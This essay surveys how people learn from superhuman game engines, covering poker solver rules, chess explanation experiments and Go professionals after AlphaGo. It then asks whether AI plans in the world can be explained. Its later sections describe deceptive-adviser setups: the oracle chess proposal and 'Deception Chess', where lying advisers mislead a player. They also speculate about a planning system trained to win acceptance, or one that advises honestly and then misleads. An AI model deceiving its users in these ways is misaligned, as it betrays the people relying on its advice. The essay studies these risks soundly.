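Part of the mechanical version's loss comes from its crude method of always taking the first action the rules allowed. The gain from adding GPT-5.5 suggests that players lose less with the same rules when they apply them with judgement. These are losses of expected value only, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents.

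### Ganzfried's rules from solved games

Sam Ganzfried and his co-authors let a program look for rules that a person could remember. Ganzfried and Yusuf generated 100,000 versions of the ten-card game, each with different chances of getting each card, and solved them all. A decision tree with four levels of questions then learned to predict the first player's bet. They read two rules off it:

1. If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's hands, check or make a tiny bet.
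2. If your hand beats 95% of the opponent's hands, and at least 10% of those hands are strong, bet everything.

The first rule roughly fits the solution above, where the cards from 3 to 6 check and the 7 bets $0.10. The second fits less well, since the 10 should bet $1.80 rather than $3. Neither rule covers bluffing with the weakest hands, so a player who followed only these two would never bluff, and an opponent who noticed could fold to every big bet. Ganzfried and Yusuf measured how close the tree's bets were to the solver's and left exploitability for later work.

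Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, looked at the defender instead. They solved 100,000 random games for each of three bet sizes: half the pot, three quarters and the full pot. Many players call at the minimum defence frequency, MDF, but this is too often when the bettor's range is much stronger. The researchers added the range advantage, RA, which is the chance that the bettor has the better hand, counting a tie as half. Their rule is to call with this share of hands:

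min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25)

Against a pot-sized bet, MDF is 50%. If the bettor's range advantage is 0.8, the rule gives 0.50 − 0.40 + 0.25 = 35%. With even ranges, it gives 50%.

The short rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.0086 for MDF alone to 0.0032, so the typical error in calling frequency fell from about 9 percentage points to 6. A quadratic formula came within 4 points but is impractical to work out at the table. When the bettor's hand is always better, the defender should never call, but the short rule still gives a calling frequency of 25% against a pot-sized bet.

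The title overstates the result, because Ganzfried and Chiswick compared the rule only with other formulas for the same decision and measured errors in frequency, not money. The random ranges may also differ from those in real games, where players have to estimate the range advantage themselves.

Players can memorise solved examples instead of rules. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, tested this on random games with two choices per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. For each new game, he reused the solution of the most similar stored game. The average exploitability was 0.013 with two stored games, 0.159 with 20 and 0.008 with 100,000. More examples made the results worse at first because the games that looked most similar often needed different strategies. A poker player who groups boards by appearance could likewise choose the wrong strategy.

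### What professionals took from Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so at six-player tables in 2019. Ganzfried and Chiswick wrote that year that aspiring players had learned relatively few usable lessons from such research.

The builders of Pluribus reported two findings that players could use. During training, the program stopped limping (entering the pot by just matching the big blind) except from the small blind, the position that has already paid half that amount. Most professionals agreed with this approach. The program also often opened the betting in a round after only calling in the previous one, which players had thought was a mistake.

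The first finding shows why such a rule should state when it applies. Ganzfried and Chiswick quote a popular book's advice that limping is for losers, but note that Claudico, an earlier two-player program whose name is Latin for "I limp", sometimes limped. With two players, the small blind acts first.

Commercial solvers have probably taught professionals more than either program, because players can enter their own situations. Still, Galfond writes in *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* that he rarely tries to play a GTO (equilibrium) strategy. Such a strategy protects against every opponent but does not exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. Scientific American's headline *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes the same habit among professionals generally.

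### Language models and mixed strategies

Provost and colleagues, who work for GTO Wizard, had language models each play 5,000 hands against the company's program. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice the 65 that a player who always folds would lose. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. Before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an opponent could easily guess what a re-raise meant. The researchers think the models look for the best action for one hand at a time and ignore the rest of the range.

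Newer models play better than older ones, but they don't mix their actions much better. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), the strongest models broke even against the exact equilibrium in 27 solved games, but none mixed its actions as the equilibrium does. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, varied its answer at only 9% of the decision points. Breaking even is weak evidence of a sound strategy, since the bettor who never bluffs in the example above also breaks even.

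Wang and colleagues tried to put the solver's mixtures into words. They first trained a small language model on posts from a poker forum, which learned to write about ranges and bluffs but still couldn't make good decisions. They then used the decision tree. For each hand, a program finds other hands in the same situation that the solver plays differently, locates the branch where the tree separates them, and turns the difference into a rule. On a flop of 4-3-3, for example, the solver bets the ten and eight of hearts but checks the king and nine of hearts, because the king is high enough to win some pots without a bet and the ten usually isn't.

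The researchers gave these rules to eight language-model setups and asked for the solver's probabilities for a new hand. They scored each answer by its average error per action:

| What the model received | Average error |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The same, plus the tree's numbers | 0.256 |
| The same, plus the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| The same, plus the rule with comparison hands | 0.100 |

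With three possible actions, an error of 0.211 means that about 32% of the probability is on the wrong actions, and an error of 0.100 means that about 15% is. In the ten-nine example, GPT-5.5 on its own folded 88% of the time. With the rule, it called 59% of the time and raised 41%, close to the solver's 63% and 37%. The numbers alone made the models worse, which suggests that a player also needs help deciding which numbers matter.

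The test has some weaknesses. The program used the solver's answer for the new hand to choose the comparison hands, so the choice may have revealed information about that answer. With the rule, two of the eight setups gave readable answers in only 15 and 29 of 100 cases. The test also included no people, who may find the rules harder to use than a language model does.

### Why one hand bluffs 30% of the time

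Suppose a player on the river bets the size of the pot with 60 winning hands and has 100 losing hands to choose bluffs from. A third of the bets should be bluffs, so the player needs 30 bluffs, and a solver might bluff with each losing hand 30% of the time. With 80 winning hands and the same losing hands, the figure would be 40%.

No feature of the hand explains the 30% bluffing frequency. Poker players often explain a bluff by a blocker, a card that makes it less likely that the opponent holds a strong hand. A blocker can be a good reason to bluff with one hand rather than another, but it would be an equally good reason to bluff every time. To test an explanation, the player can remove some of the winning hands from the range and run the solver again. If the bluffing frequency falls, the blocker was at most part of the reason.

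There may be no reason for the exact split. If the 100 losing hands are equally good for bluffing, always bluffing with the same 30 works as well as bluffing with each of them 30% of the time. Ganzfried and Chiswick note that a game can have several equilibria, so another solver might bluff with the same hand 0% or 60% of the time, and both answers could be right.

A player who wants a simpler strategy can remember to bluff with about one hand for every two winning hands at a pot-sized bet, or one for every three at half the pot, and choose the bluffing hands in advance. Each weak hand is then always bluffed or always checked, but the overall proportion of bluffs is still right.

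Simplifying one hand at a time is riskier. Galfond (2026), in *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, describes players who skip frightening river bluffs in many similar situations because the solver values each one at zero. Each skipped bluff loses nothing on its own, but a sharp opponent eventually notices that these players rarely bluff. In the example with 60 winning hands, a player who drops all 30 bluffs earns 100 instead of 150 with each winning hand once the opponent starts folding.

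## Testing whether the player has learned

A program can calculate how much expected value a player loses by using a simplified poker strategy, but the value of an explanation of a chess or Go move depends on what the player does with it. Finding the explained move again is weak evidence of learning, since the player may just remember it. Better evidence comes from how the player handles new positions, replies outside the main line, and games played weeks later.

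### From an engine's tree to a paragraph

Cui and colleagues tested whether written strategies help players choose better moves. For each of 100 Lichess puzzles, a language model turned the engine's tree of moves, which included three replies at each of the opponent's turns, into a short paragraph for the solver. The model was either o3 or gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker at chess than o3.

Some writers also received the themes that Lichess players had voted for, such as "fork", and others received only the themes. In another version, the model criticised its own paragraph and revised it up to three times.

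The test of a paragraph works as follows:

1. The player reads it and makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks up to three replies for the opponent, and the player answers each one.
3. Stockfish evaluates the positions after these answers.
4. The test continues from the position that is worst for the player, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the puzzle ends.

If the three answers lead to expected scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.35, the test continues from the position scored 0.35. With five opponent turns, the player makes 16 moves, whereas testing every combination of three replies would take 364. The Lichess formula converts the final position's evaluation to a score between 0 and 1. The test may have skipped a harder reply, so this score is an upper limit on how the player would do against the worst case.

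Language models were the players in the main experiment:

| What the player received | o3's score | gpt-oss-120b's score |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| The names of the themes | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's paragraph, written from the themes | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| o3's paragraph, written from the engine's tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same paragraph after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
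| The engine's tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The paragraphs written from the tree gave both players large gains and were also compact. In a puzzle where the opponent moves once, covering five replies instead of one increased the tree from 3 moves to 11, but o3's paragraph only about doubled in length.

Paragraphs written from the themes alone were much less effective. They raised o3's score by 0.026, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The weaker player gained 0.280, but partly because o3 had added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the paragraphs, o3 scored 0.519, worse than with no help.

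In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 gives check, and Black's only legal capture is to take it with the king. Given only the themes, both writers told Black to capture something with the queen, which is illegal. A player who is given a theme such as "fork" or "king safety" knows what kind of idea to look for but still has to find the move.

Revision improved o3's paragraphs but often made gpt-oss-120b's worse. In the same puzzle, the weaker model's revised text described Black's position as lost and Black as behind in material, although the remaining pieces it listed gave Black 25 points to White's 15.

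### Where students and language models disagreed

Cui and colleagues then tested 30 university students, most of them with Chess.com ratings below 1300. The 30 puzzles came from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*, whose printed solutions served as the human-written descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's paragraph. The best possible score was 0.722.

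| Description | Students, main reply only | Students, up to three replies | o3, main reply only | o3, up to three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| The book's | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| o3's | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |

Both the book's solutions and o3's paragraphs helped the students. With up to three replies, the book's solutions closed about a third of the gap between the students' unaided score and the best possible one. But the gain from o3's paragraphs halved, from 0.152 when the opponent played only the main reply to 0.076 when the test included other replies, while the gain from the book fell much less, from 0.121 to 0.094. If the test had covered only the main line, o3's paragraphs would therefore have looked like the better teaching material.

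This is surprising, because o3's paragraphs covered several replies and the book's solutions were often a single sentence. For one puzzle, the book says that the queen sacrifice on d5 is temporary, since a knight fork wins the queen back. o3 gave the same line and two other defences, but called the black knight on d5 a pawn. Knowing that the fork is the point may help a student work out what to do against another defence, without having to find the right entry in a longer list and trust it.

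With o3 as the player instead of the students, o3's own paragraphs beat the book's on both tests. Someone who used a language model to choose between the two descriptions would have chosen the one that helped the students less against varied replies. The book's advantage with students was only 0.018, though, and scores varied by about 0.125 from student to student, so it could be chance.

A language model's own ability also affects the result. In xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored only 0.083 without help and 0.453 with the engine's tree, while the best possible score was 0.651. The tree contained the right answers to the replies it covered, so a player who followed it should have come close to the maximum. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 treated the tree as a hint and relied on its own weak play.

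The students could read the description throughout each puzzle, so the experiment measured how well people can follow a description, not whether they learned anything they could use in the next game. The puzzles were also tactical, so the results provide little evidence about strategic moves. No group of students received the engine's lines without words, so the value of the wording itself is unknown.

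### Professional Go players since AlphaGo

Records of professional Go games give a much longer view. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo judge every decision. The quality of a move is

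100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would give 52% and the player's gives 49%, the quality is 97.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available. Familiar moves improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this adds up to about 18 percentage points that players used to lose.

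The researchers also studied new moves, which they defined as moves that made the sequence from the start of the game different from every earlier game in the collection. Players began to leave known sequences sooner, and their new moves improved more than their familiar ones. A new move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one before 2016, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Bilalić reports that Choi and colleagues found a similar rise. The quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until a free engine appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

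### Seeing the moves or seeing the analysis

Players had access to AlphaGo's games before they had free engines, so the effects of the two can be compared. From March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations. The free program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, and tools such as Lizzie soon showed its candidate moves, the expected replies and the win rate after each. Players could also try their own move and see how the engine would respond.

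Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the gap between the release of AlphaGo's games and the release of free engines to separate the effects of studying each. They examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020 and measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with Leela Zero's choice. Players improved very little while they had only AlphaGo's games. After the free engines came out, the loss per move fell markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves, with no such improvement between moves 51 and 140.

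Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29, and players in the army had little time for Go and no computer fast enough for an engine. The table shows how much more the other professionals improved than those in service:

| Period | Extra reduction in loss per move | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's games only | 0.076 points | 0.133 |
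| After the free engines | 0.278 points | 0.094 |

Only the gain in the bottom row is statistically significant. The researchers concluded that players learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the estimate for the earlier period is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the later one, though the trend for all players was also flat in those months. The free engines also gave players far more material. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, while a player with Leela Zero could analyse any position for as long as they liked.

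Army service itself might have harmed players' decisions. To check, the researchers compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with those who did not, and found no significant difference.

Lizzie also showed players only numbers and lines, with no explanation in words. Players could test their own ideas against these. The study is therefore good evidence for letting players question an engine, but it does not show that written explanations add anything.

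### Memorised openings

Players may have improved by copying the engine's moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when human Go games from the last 300 years were replayed through a program like AlphaGo Zero, the program's choices matched the players' moves much more often from 2017 onward. The paper suggests that people copy the engine's solutions and pass them on.

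In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the whole gain:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- Players' answers improved even when the opponent had just left the engine's sequence.
- New moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The result also held after the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the earlier records, so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

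These checks rule out memorised whole-board sequences as the only cause. They are less convincing about corners, because Go players memorise corner sequences and the same corner can occur on an otherwise new board. A memorised corner move would then count as a good decision in an unfamiliar position. It might also differ from KataGo's first choice, because the player learned it from another engine or because several moves are about equally good.

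Players improved most in the early part of the game, which could mean either that they understood the opening better or that they learned better patterns for it.

A smaller loss per move also does not prove that the player has learned. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an engine to cheat in an online match. Her average loss in the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. The measure detected the help, as Shin and colleagues intended, but learning could lower the loss in the same way, so a test of learning has to be done without the engine.

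### Learners who rely on the engine

Results from online chess are less encouraging than those from professional Go. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 Lichess players for more than five years. After a game, Lichess players can have an engine show them how much each move gained or lost and what the best alternative was.

Players who asked for reviews improved more than others, but this apparent benefit disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation, since motivated players both ask for more reviews and improve more anyway. Stronger players used the reviews more often and more productively, which widened the gap in skill. The researchers also found that access to the engine reduced the variety of play, because players converged on the same strategies.

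Reviews may help players even though the average effect was zero. Players reviewed an average of 1.2 of their first 50 games, and most commonly none, so a small benefit per review would be hard to detect. Riedl and Bogert also could not directly measure how carefully players studied the feedback.

In an experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, more than 200 chess-club members trained for 12 weeks against an engine that matched their level. According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, every student received an alert when the position contained an important opportunity, but the alert did not give the move. After the student had played, the program confirmed the move or showed the better one with an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups, which differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move,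 the idea behind it and a continuation.

According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. The button group played better during training but worse in tests without help. They pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, and they played 24% fewer training games.

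The learning loss came mainly from requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. More motivated students lost less, but stronger players lost no less than beginners. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

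Students who used the button got more explanation than the other students but learned less. An explanation seems to help more after the player has tried to find the move. But part of the difference may come from the button users playing fewer games, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

The students knew that they were using the button too much. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that 40% of them chose a version with no tips in a survey about future training. She adds that both groups learned more than club members who had not used the platform. That comparison is weaker because those members were outside the experiment.

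Older chess computers seem to have worked better as opponents. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an estimate that training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 Elo points a year. One year's gain would be enough to score 51.6% against a former equal. Players still had to find every move themselves, and tournaments banned the computers.

### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

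Sometimes the engine's best move is the wrong one to teach. Suppose move A has an expected score of 0.80 if the player finds the follow-up and 0.30 if not, and the player finds it 40% of the time. Move B has an expected score of 0.70 with the right follow-up and 0.50 without it, and the player finds it 90% of the time. For this player, the expected score is 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 for move A and 0.63 + 0.05 = 0.68 for move B.

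*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes engines built to choose moves like B. They played chess variants in which a strong engine and a weaker partner share a side. Ordinary engines made poor partners because they do not allow for other players' mistakes. The new engines did better in these games than an engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at normal chess.

The partners in these experiments were weaker engines, so the results do not show that people would play better with such an agent or learn from it. They do suggest that players should not fail a test for missing the engine's move if they chose another because they understood what would come next.

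### A test for an explanation

The studies above each leave out something that a convincing test needs. The students in Cui and colleagues' experiment kept the text in front of them, and the Go records cannot show what each player studied. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts solved new puzzles, but without a comparison group or a later test. A better test would go like this:

1. Give every player a set of positions without help, and ask for the move and the reason for it.
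2. Divide the players at random. One group studies the engine's lines with the explanation, and the other studies the same lines for the same time without any words. Both groups choose a move before they see the answer.
3. Take the material away and test both groups on new positions. In some, the opponent plays the main line. In others, the opponent plays the engine's second or third choice, or a reply that Maia predicts for players at that level.
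4. Include positions that look similar but where the idea fails, such as a rook's-pawn attack when Black still has a knight on f6.
5. Repeat the test a few weeks later with more new positions, assigned at random to the two dates.

The score should be the expected result of the position each player reaches, as in the puzzle study, so that a second-best move lowers the score only by as much as it worsens the position. The difference between the two groups' gains then measures how much the verbal explanations added.

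| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Both groups improve equally on new positions | The lines taught the idea, and the words added little |
| The group with words does better only on the main line | The explanation did not prepare players for other replies |
| The group with words uses the idea where it fails | The explanation left out the conditions |
| The groups differ at first but not weeks later | The players forgot the explanation |

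The groups need to be fairly large. If the standard deviation of players' scores is 0.125, as it was among the students, and the words raise the average score by 0.05, a common rule of thumb gives 16 × (0.125 / 0.05)² = 100 players in each group. Measuring each player's gain from their own first score can reduce this number.

A coach with a few pupils can teach each pupil one idea with words and another with lines of moves alone, switching which idea gets the words from one pupil to the next. This test is too small to settle whether words help in general, but the coach can see from a pupil's wrong moves in new positions which part of the explanation needs work.

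## What games can and cannot show about explaining plans in the world

Suppose a system that plans better than any manager advises a retailer to close a profitable warehouse, and the managers want to know why. They have much the same problem as a chess player trying to understand an engine's strategic move, because any benefit will come late and could come in many different ways. But a game gives the player several kinds of help that the managers lack.

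### How a business plan differs from a chess move

Games make the explainer's job look easier than it would be elsewhere, because a chess player and an engine both aim to win and the explainer never has to defend that goal. At the retailer, the finance director may want profit this year and the staff may want to keep their jobs, while the system may be maximising sales over ten years. The managers could accept every step of its reasoning and still be right to reject the plan. Even in Go, AlphaGo confused players by giving up points, because they valued the margin of victory and its training did not reward it.

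The rules of chess also determine every reply the opponent can make, and both players see the whole board. The retailer doesn't know its rivals' contracts, and nobody has a complete list of what a rival, a landlord or a regulator might do. Poker players can't see all the cards, but they know the rules, so a program can still calculate how much a simplified strategy loses. Not knowing the rules is a bigger problem than not seeing the cards, because neither the plan nor its explanation can cover a reply that nobody has thought of.

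The case for closing a warehouse may in one respect be easier to explain than a chess move, because it may depend on a few facts that someone can look up, such as a lease that ends in two years. A network's preference for a quiet move can depend on thousands of activations that have no names.

A player who doubts an explanation can play the rejected move on a board and see how a free engine replies. A retailer whose AI system recommends closing a warehouse can close it only once, and will never see what would have happened otherwise. It could run a simulation, but if the same system built the simulation, a mistake about customers would probably appear in both the plan and the test. Most checks on an engine's reasons depend on being able to try the alternative easily, so they work poorly for plans in the world.

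Engines also build up a record over thousands of games. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 150 to 200 independent trials to tell an adviser whose plans succeed 60% of the time from one whose plans succeed half the time. A company that closes one warehouse a year would need well over a century to collect that many. Even a long record can hide a weakness, as KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups showed, so a planner with a shorter record could have one too.

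The biggest advantage of explaining real plans over explaining engine moves is that a planner built on a language model writes in words and can answer questions. AlphaZero was trained without language, so researchers had to extract its concepts from its activations. This advantage is smaller than it seems because, as with QUEEN, a written reason may not be what led to the choice.

Finally, a chess engine gains nothing if the player believes a false explanation. A planning system might benefit if its training rewarded it for getting plans accepted, and so might a company selling it. All the experiments with players described so far used explanations that were meant to help.

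### Learning from the engine or trusting the winner

One reason for optimism is that people have learned from game engines that nobody built to teach. Go professionals made better moves once they could consult free engines, and four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying a few examples. A planner that can discuss its plan, adjust to the listener and offer another example should be easier to learn from than these engines were.

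A member of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, took a similar view when offering up to $100 for a good written explanation of AlphaGo's move 37. The writer thought people can understand most strategies AI has found if someone explains them properly, so requiring plans to be explainable might have little downside. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 in 2018, gave its supporting characters unusually many resources early on, and most players could follow the idea as soon as they saw it. The writer wanted to test move 37 because it was the closest thing to a counterexample.

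This view depends on it being easier to judge a plan than to invent one. The 2016 match offers some support, since professionals who could not have beaten AlphaGo worked out that its move 79 in game 4 was a mistake.

A Go player who replied to the post was more sceptical. He thought commentators could only tell after-the-fact stories about move 37, and that the next stronger program would overturn those stories. He added that average amateurs like himself had dropped old corner sequences because others said they were bad, without the skill to see why. David Wu, KataGo's creator, takes a milder view. He guesses that professionals gained more from the engines' fast and consistent feedback on their mistakes than from any big change in strategy.

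If they are right, players trusted the moves because the engines won, and looked for reasons afterwards. Commentators needed the rest of each game to tell AlphaGo's sound move 37 from its mistaken move 87. The retailer's managers would have to wait years to see how a plan turned out, and even a good plan could fail through bad luck.

The sceptical reading fits the evidence better for plans whose benefit comes late, because the people who learned from engines saw the right answer, or a reply to their own idea, within minutes. The optimistic reading is more convincing for plans that someone can break into claims and check one at a time.

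### Advisers who want the player to lose

Chess can also show what happens when the explainer is dishonest. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training two kinds of adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The oracle in the title is a system that can only send and receive messages. Both advisers would be much stronger than the player, who would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one they had.

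The hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good and fail a few turns later, so it needs to know what looks good to people as well as what is good. The friendly adviser can also struggle to persuade the player, because the strongest move may look strange and the hostile adviser can say anything the friendly one says.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a player's own move has an expected score of 0.50. Friendly advice raises this to 0.60 and hostile advice lowers it to 0.20, and the adviser is friendly 70% of the time:

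| What the player does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 0.50 |
| Follows all the advice | 0.48 |
| Rejects half the bad advice and none of the good | 0.525 |
| Rejects half the bad advice and 40% of the good | 0.497 |

The explanations help only in the third row. A suspicious player who rejects too many good moves would do as well without an adviser.

Miller and colleagues wanted to measure how high the chance that an adviser is friendly must be before players benefit from listening to it. A threshold of 40%, below which players ignored the adviser, would be worse news than one of 20% for people who hope to use a powerful AI system as an adviser. To see whether advice had any effect, they suggested having the player choose a move first, then either keep it or switch to one the adviser proposed.

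They also warned against testing players who have nothing to lose. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, someone with no other information should follow any adviser with more than a 10% chance of being friendly. A retailer close to bankruptcy might accept the warehouse plan for the same reason, whatever it thought of the explanation.

In 2023 a LessWrong member called Zane tried a version with people and reported the first game in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a computer opponent and discussed each move online with three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose.

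| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Officially 1600, by Zane's estimate 1200–1300 | Officially 1400, probably lower |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost on move 34 |
| Finding the liars | Alex thought one of the liars was probably the honest adviser | Max named both, after learning that there were two |

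Alex's expected score without help was about 9%, given the gap of about 400 rating points, so the advice probably helped. But the ratings are rough, and the computer gave away pawns for no reason.

Alex concentrated more on judging the moves than on working out who was honest. He found it much easier to compare the suggestions than to think of a good move himself. He also avoided risky-looking positions, so he rejected some good advice. On move 30, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended pushing a pawn to f7 and giving up material for what he saw as a simple win. Everyone distrusted the sacrifice, and Alex played something else and still won.

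On move 21, Zane and one of the liars both favoured putting the queen on d5. The other liar, Aphyer, also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and moved the queen to d3. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped on d5 and that d3 was the best square. Even if Alex had realised that Aphyer was trying to mislead him, he would not have known whether the worry was justified.

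Aphyer had planned to give Alex honest advice for most of the game and betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed first. Alex thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser. A longer game might have ended differently. A planning system could also give good advice for years and then mislead people on an important decision.

In the second game, Max was short of time on move 22 when a lying adviser told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once and lost his queen. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying, though he didn't say when he had become sure.

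Zane noticed that the advisers in this game could hardly discuss lines longer than a move or two, because Max could not follow them. They argued about general strategy instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show that he was right. One forum member concluded that debate between AI systems is a poor safety technique, since either side can appeal to general rules while the right answer depends on details. Another objected that Max's trouble with chess notation had spoiled the test. A third replied that people who ask for expert help are often confused about the basics, so the advisers should have dealt with Max's confusion.

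Two games are too few to show how often liars succeed. Zane never organised a third, and *Deception chess*, a Chess.com post seeking volunteers, says few people had signed up, especially as advisers.

Another forum member wrote debates about single positions, playing both the honest and the dishonest adviser. One reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com when in practice, first sided with the honest adviser, then switched because the honest adviser's line was too long to check and had missed a strong move. In a second position the reader could ask questions, and even set a trap by pretending to ignore both advisers, but chose the dishonest adviser's move with 75% confidence. An engine scored that move at −2 and the honest adviser's at +2.

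The refutation started with a pawn capture that the reader had never asked the honest adviser about. A manager with two competing plans could avoid this mistake by asking each system about the other's most important claim. That may not be enough, because even after seeing the engine's analysis and playing six moves into the refutation, the reader could not see why Black was winning.

Forum members suggested better tests, such as ten games in a row or single decisions on which strong players agree. One pointed out that a whole game lets the player learn who is honest from how earlier advice turned out. Single decisions remove that feedback, so they resemble the warehouse case more closely.

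### Proofs that few people understand

Like games, mathematics has an agreed goal and complete rules, but it needs no repeated trials because one correct proof settles a question. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that a program could confirm before mathematicians understood them.

On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language with a checker that tests each logical step. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the written proof is 166 pages long.

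Few mathematicians doubt the result, because the Lean code passed the check. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. A chess player has the same trouble with an engine's main line, which lists the moves without explaining the plan behind them.

The check also covers only the statements in the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the Lean version of one estimate is weaker than the one in the written proof. This does not make the main result false, but a reader cannot assume that Lean has confirmed every sentence of the paper. QUEEN's training similarly did not check its words.

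On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code with no conventional written proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why people trust such a check. The part of Lean that checks the logic is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

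A day later, two organisations that work on Lean certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

Reading all 17 million lines of the proof at ten seconds a line would take someone about 24 working years. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has already cut it to roughly 76,000 lines, which would take about five working weeks to read. Mathematicians can shorten a proof because it contains every step of the argument, whereas an endgame table contains only results. A shorter proof may still not reveal the main idea.

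Alessandro Maria Masullo released a draft proof, written without AI, within hours of Alpöge's announcement. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the draft is 900 pages long and mathematicians are still working through it. Datta reports gaps in its logic. Mathematicians can read Masullo's proof but cannot yet trust it, so for now the only proof they can trust is one they do not understand.

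No program can check the whole warehouse plan the way Lean checks a proof. A program could confirm that the remaining warehouses have room for the stock, but not that customers will accept slower deliveries. It is also unclear whether systems that can prove such theorems will be good planners, and Understanding AI suggests that they might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Evidence from outside games

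The most direct test of a system's explanations would be to have experts predict how its plans will turn out before anyone knows the results. Half the experts would get the plans with explanations and half only the plans, and all of them would also predict what happens if one condition changes. Delivery routes, pricing and laboratory experiments would suit this test because they involve many similar decisions with quick results. If the explanations do not improve the predictions, they have probably taught the experts little, however convincing they sound.

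Researchers could then mix in plans that a capable system has altered to look sound but fail. They would need to count both the good plans the experts reject and the bad ones they accept, and repeat the test with experts of different ability. If the experts' accuracy fell sharply as the system's advantage grew, that would support the forum member who distrusts debate.

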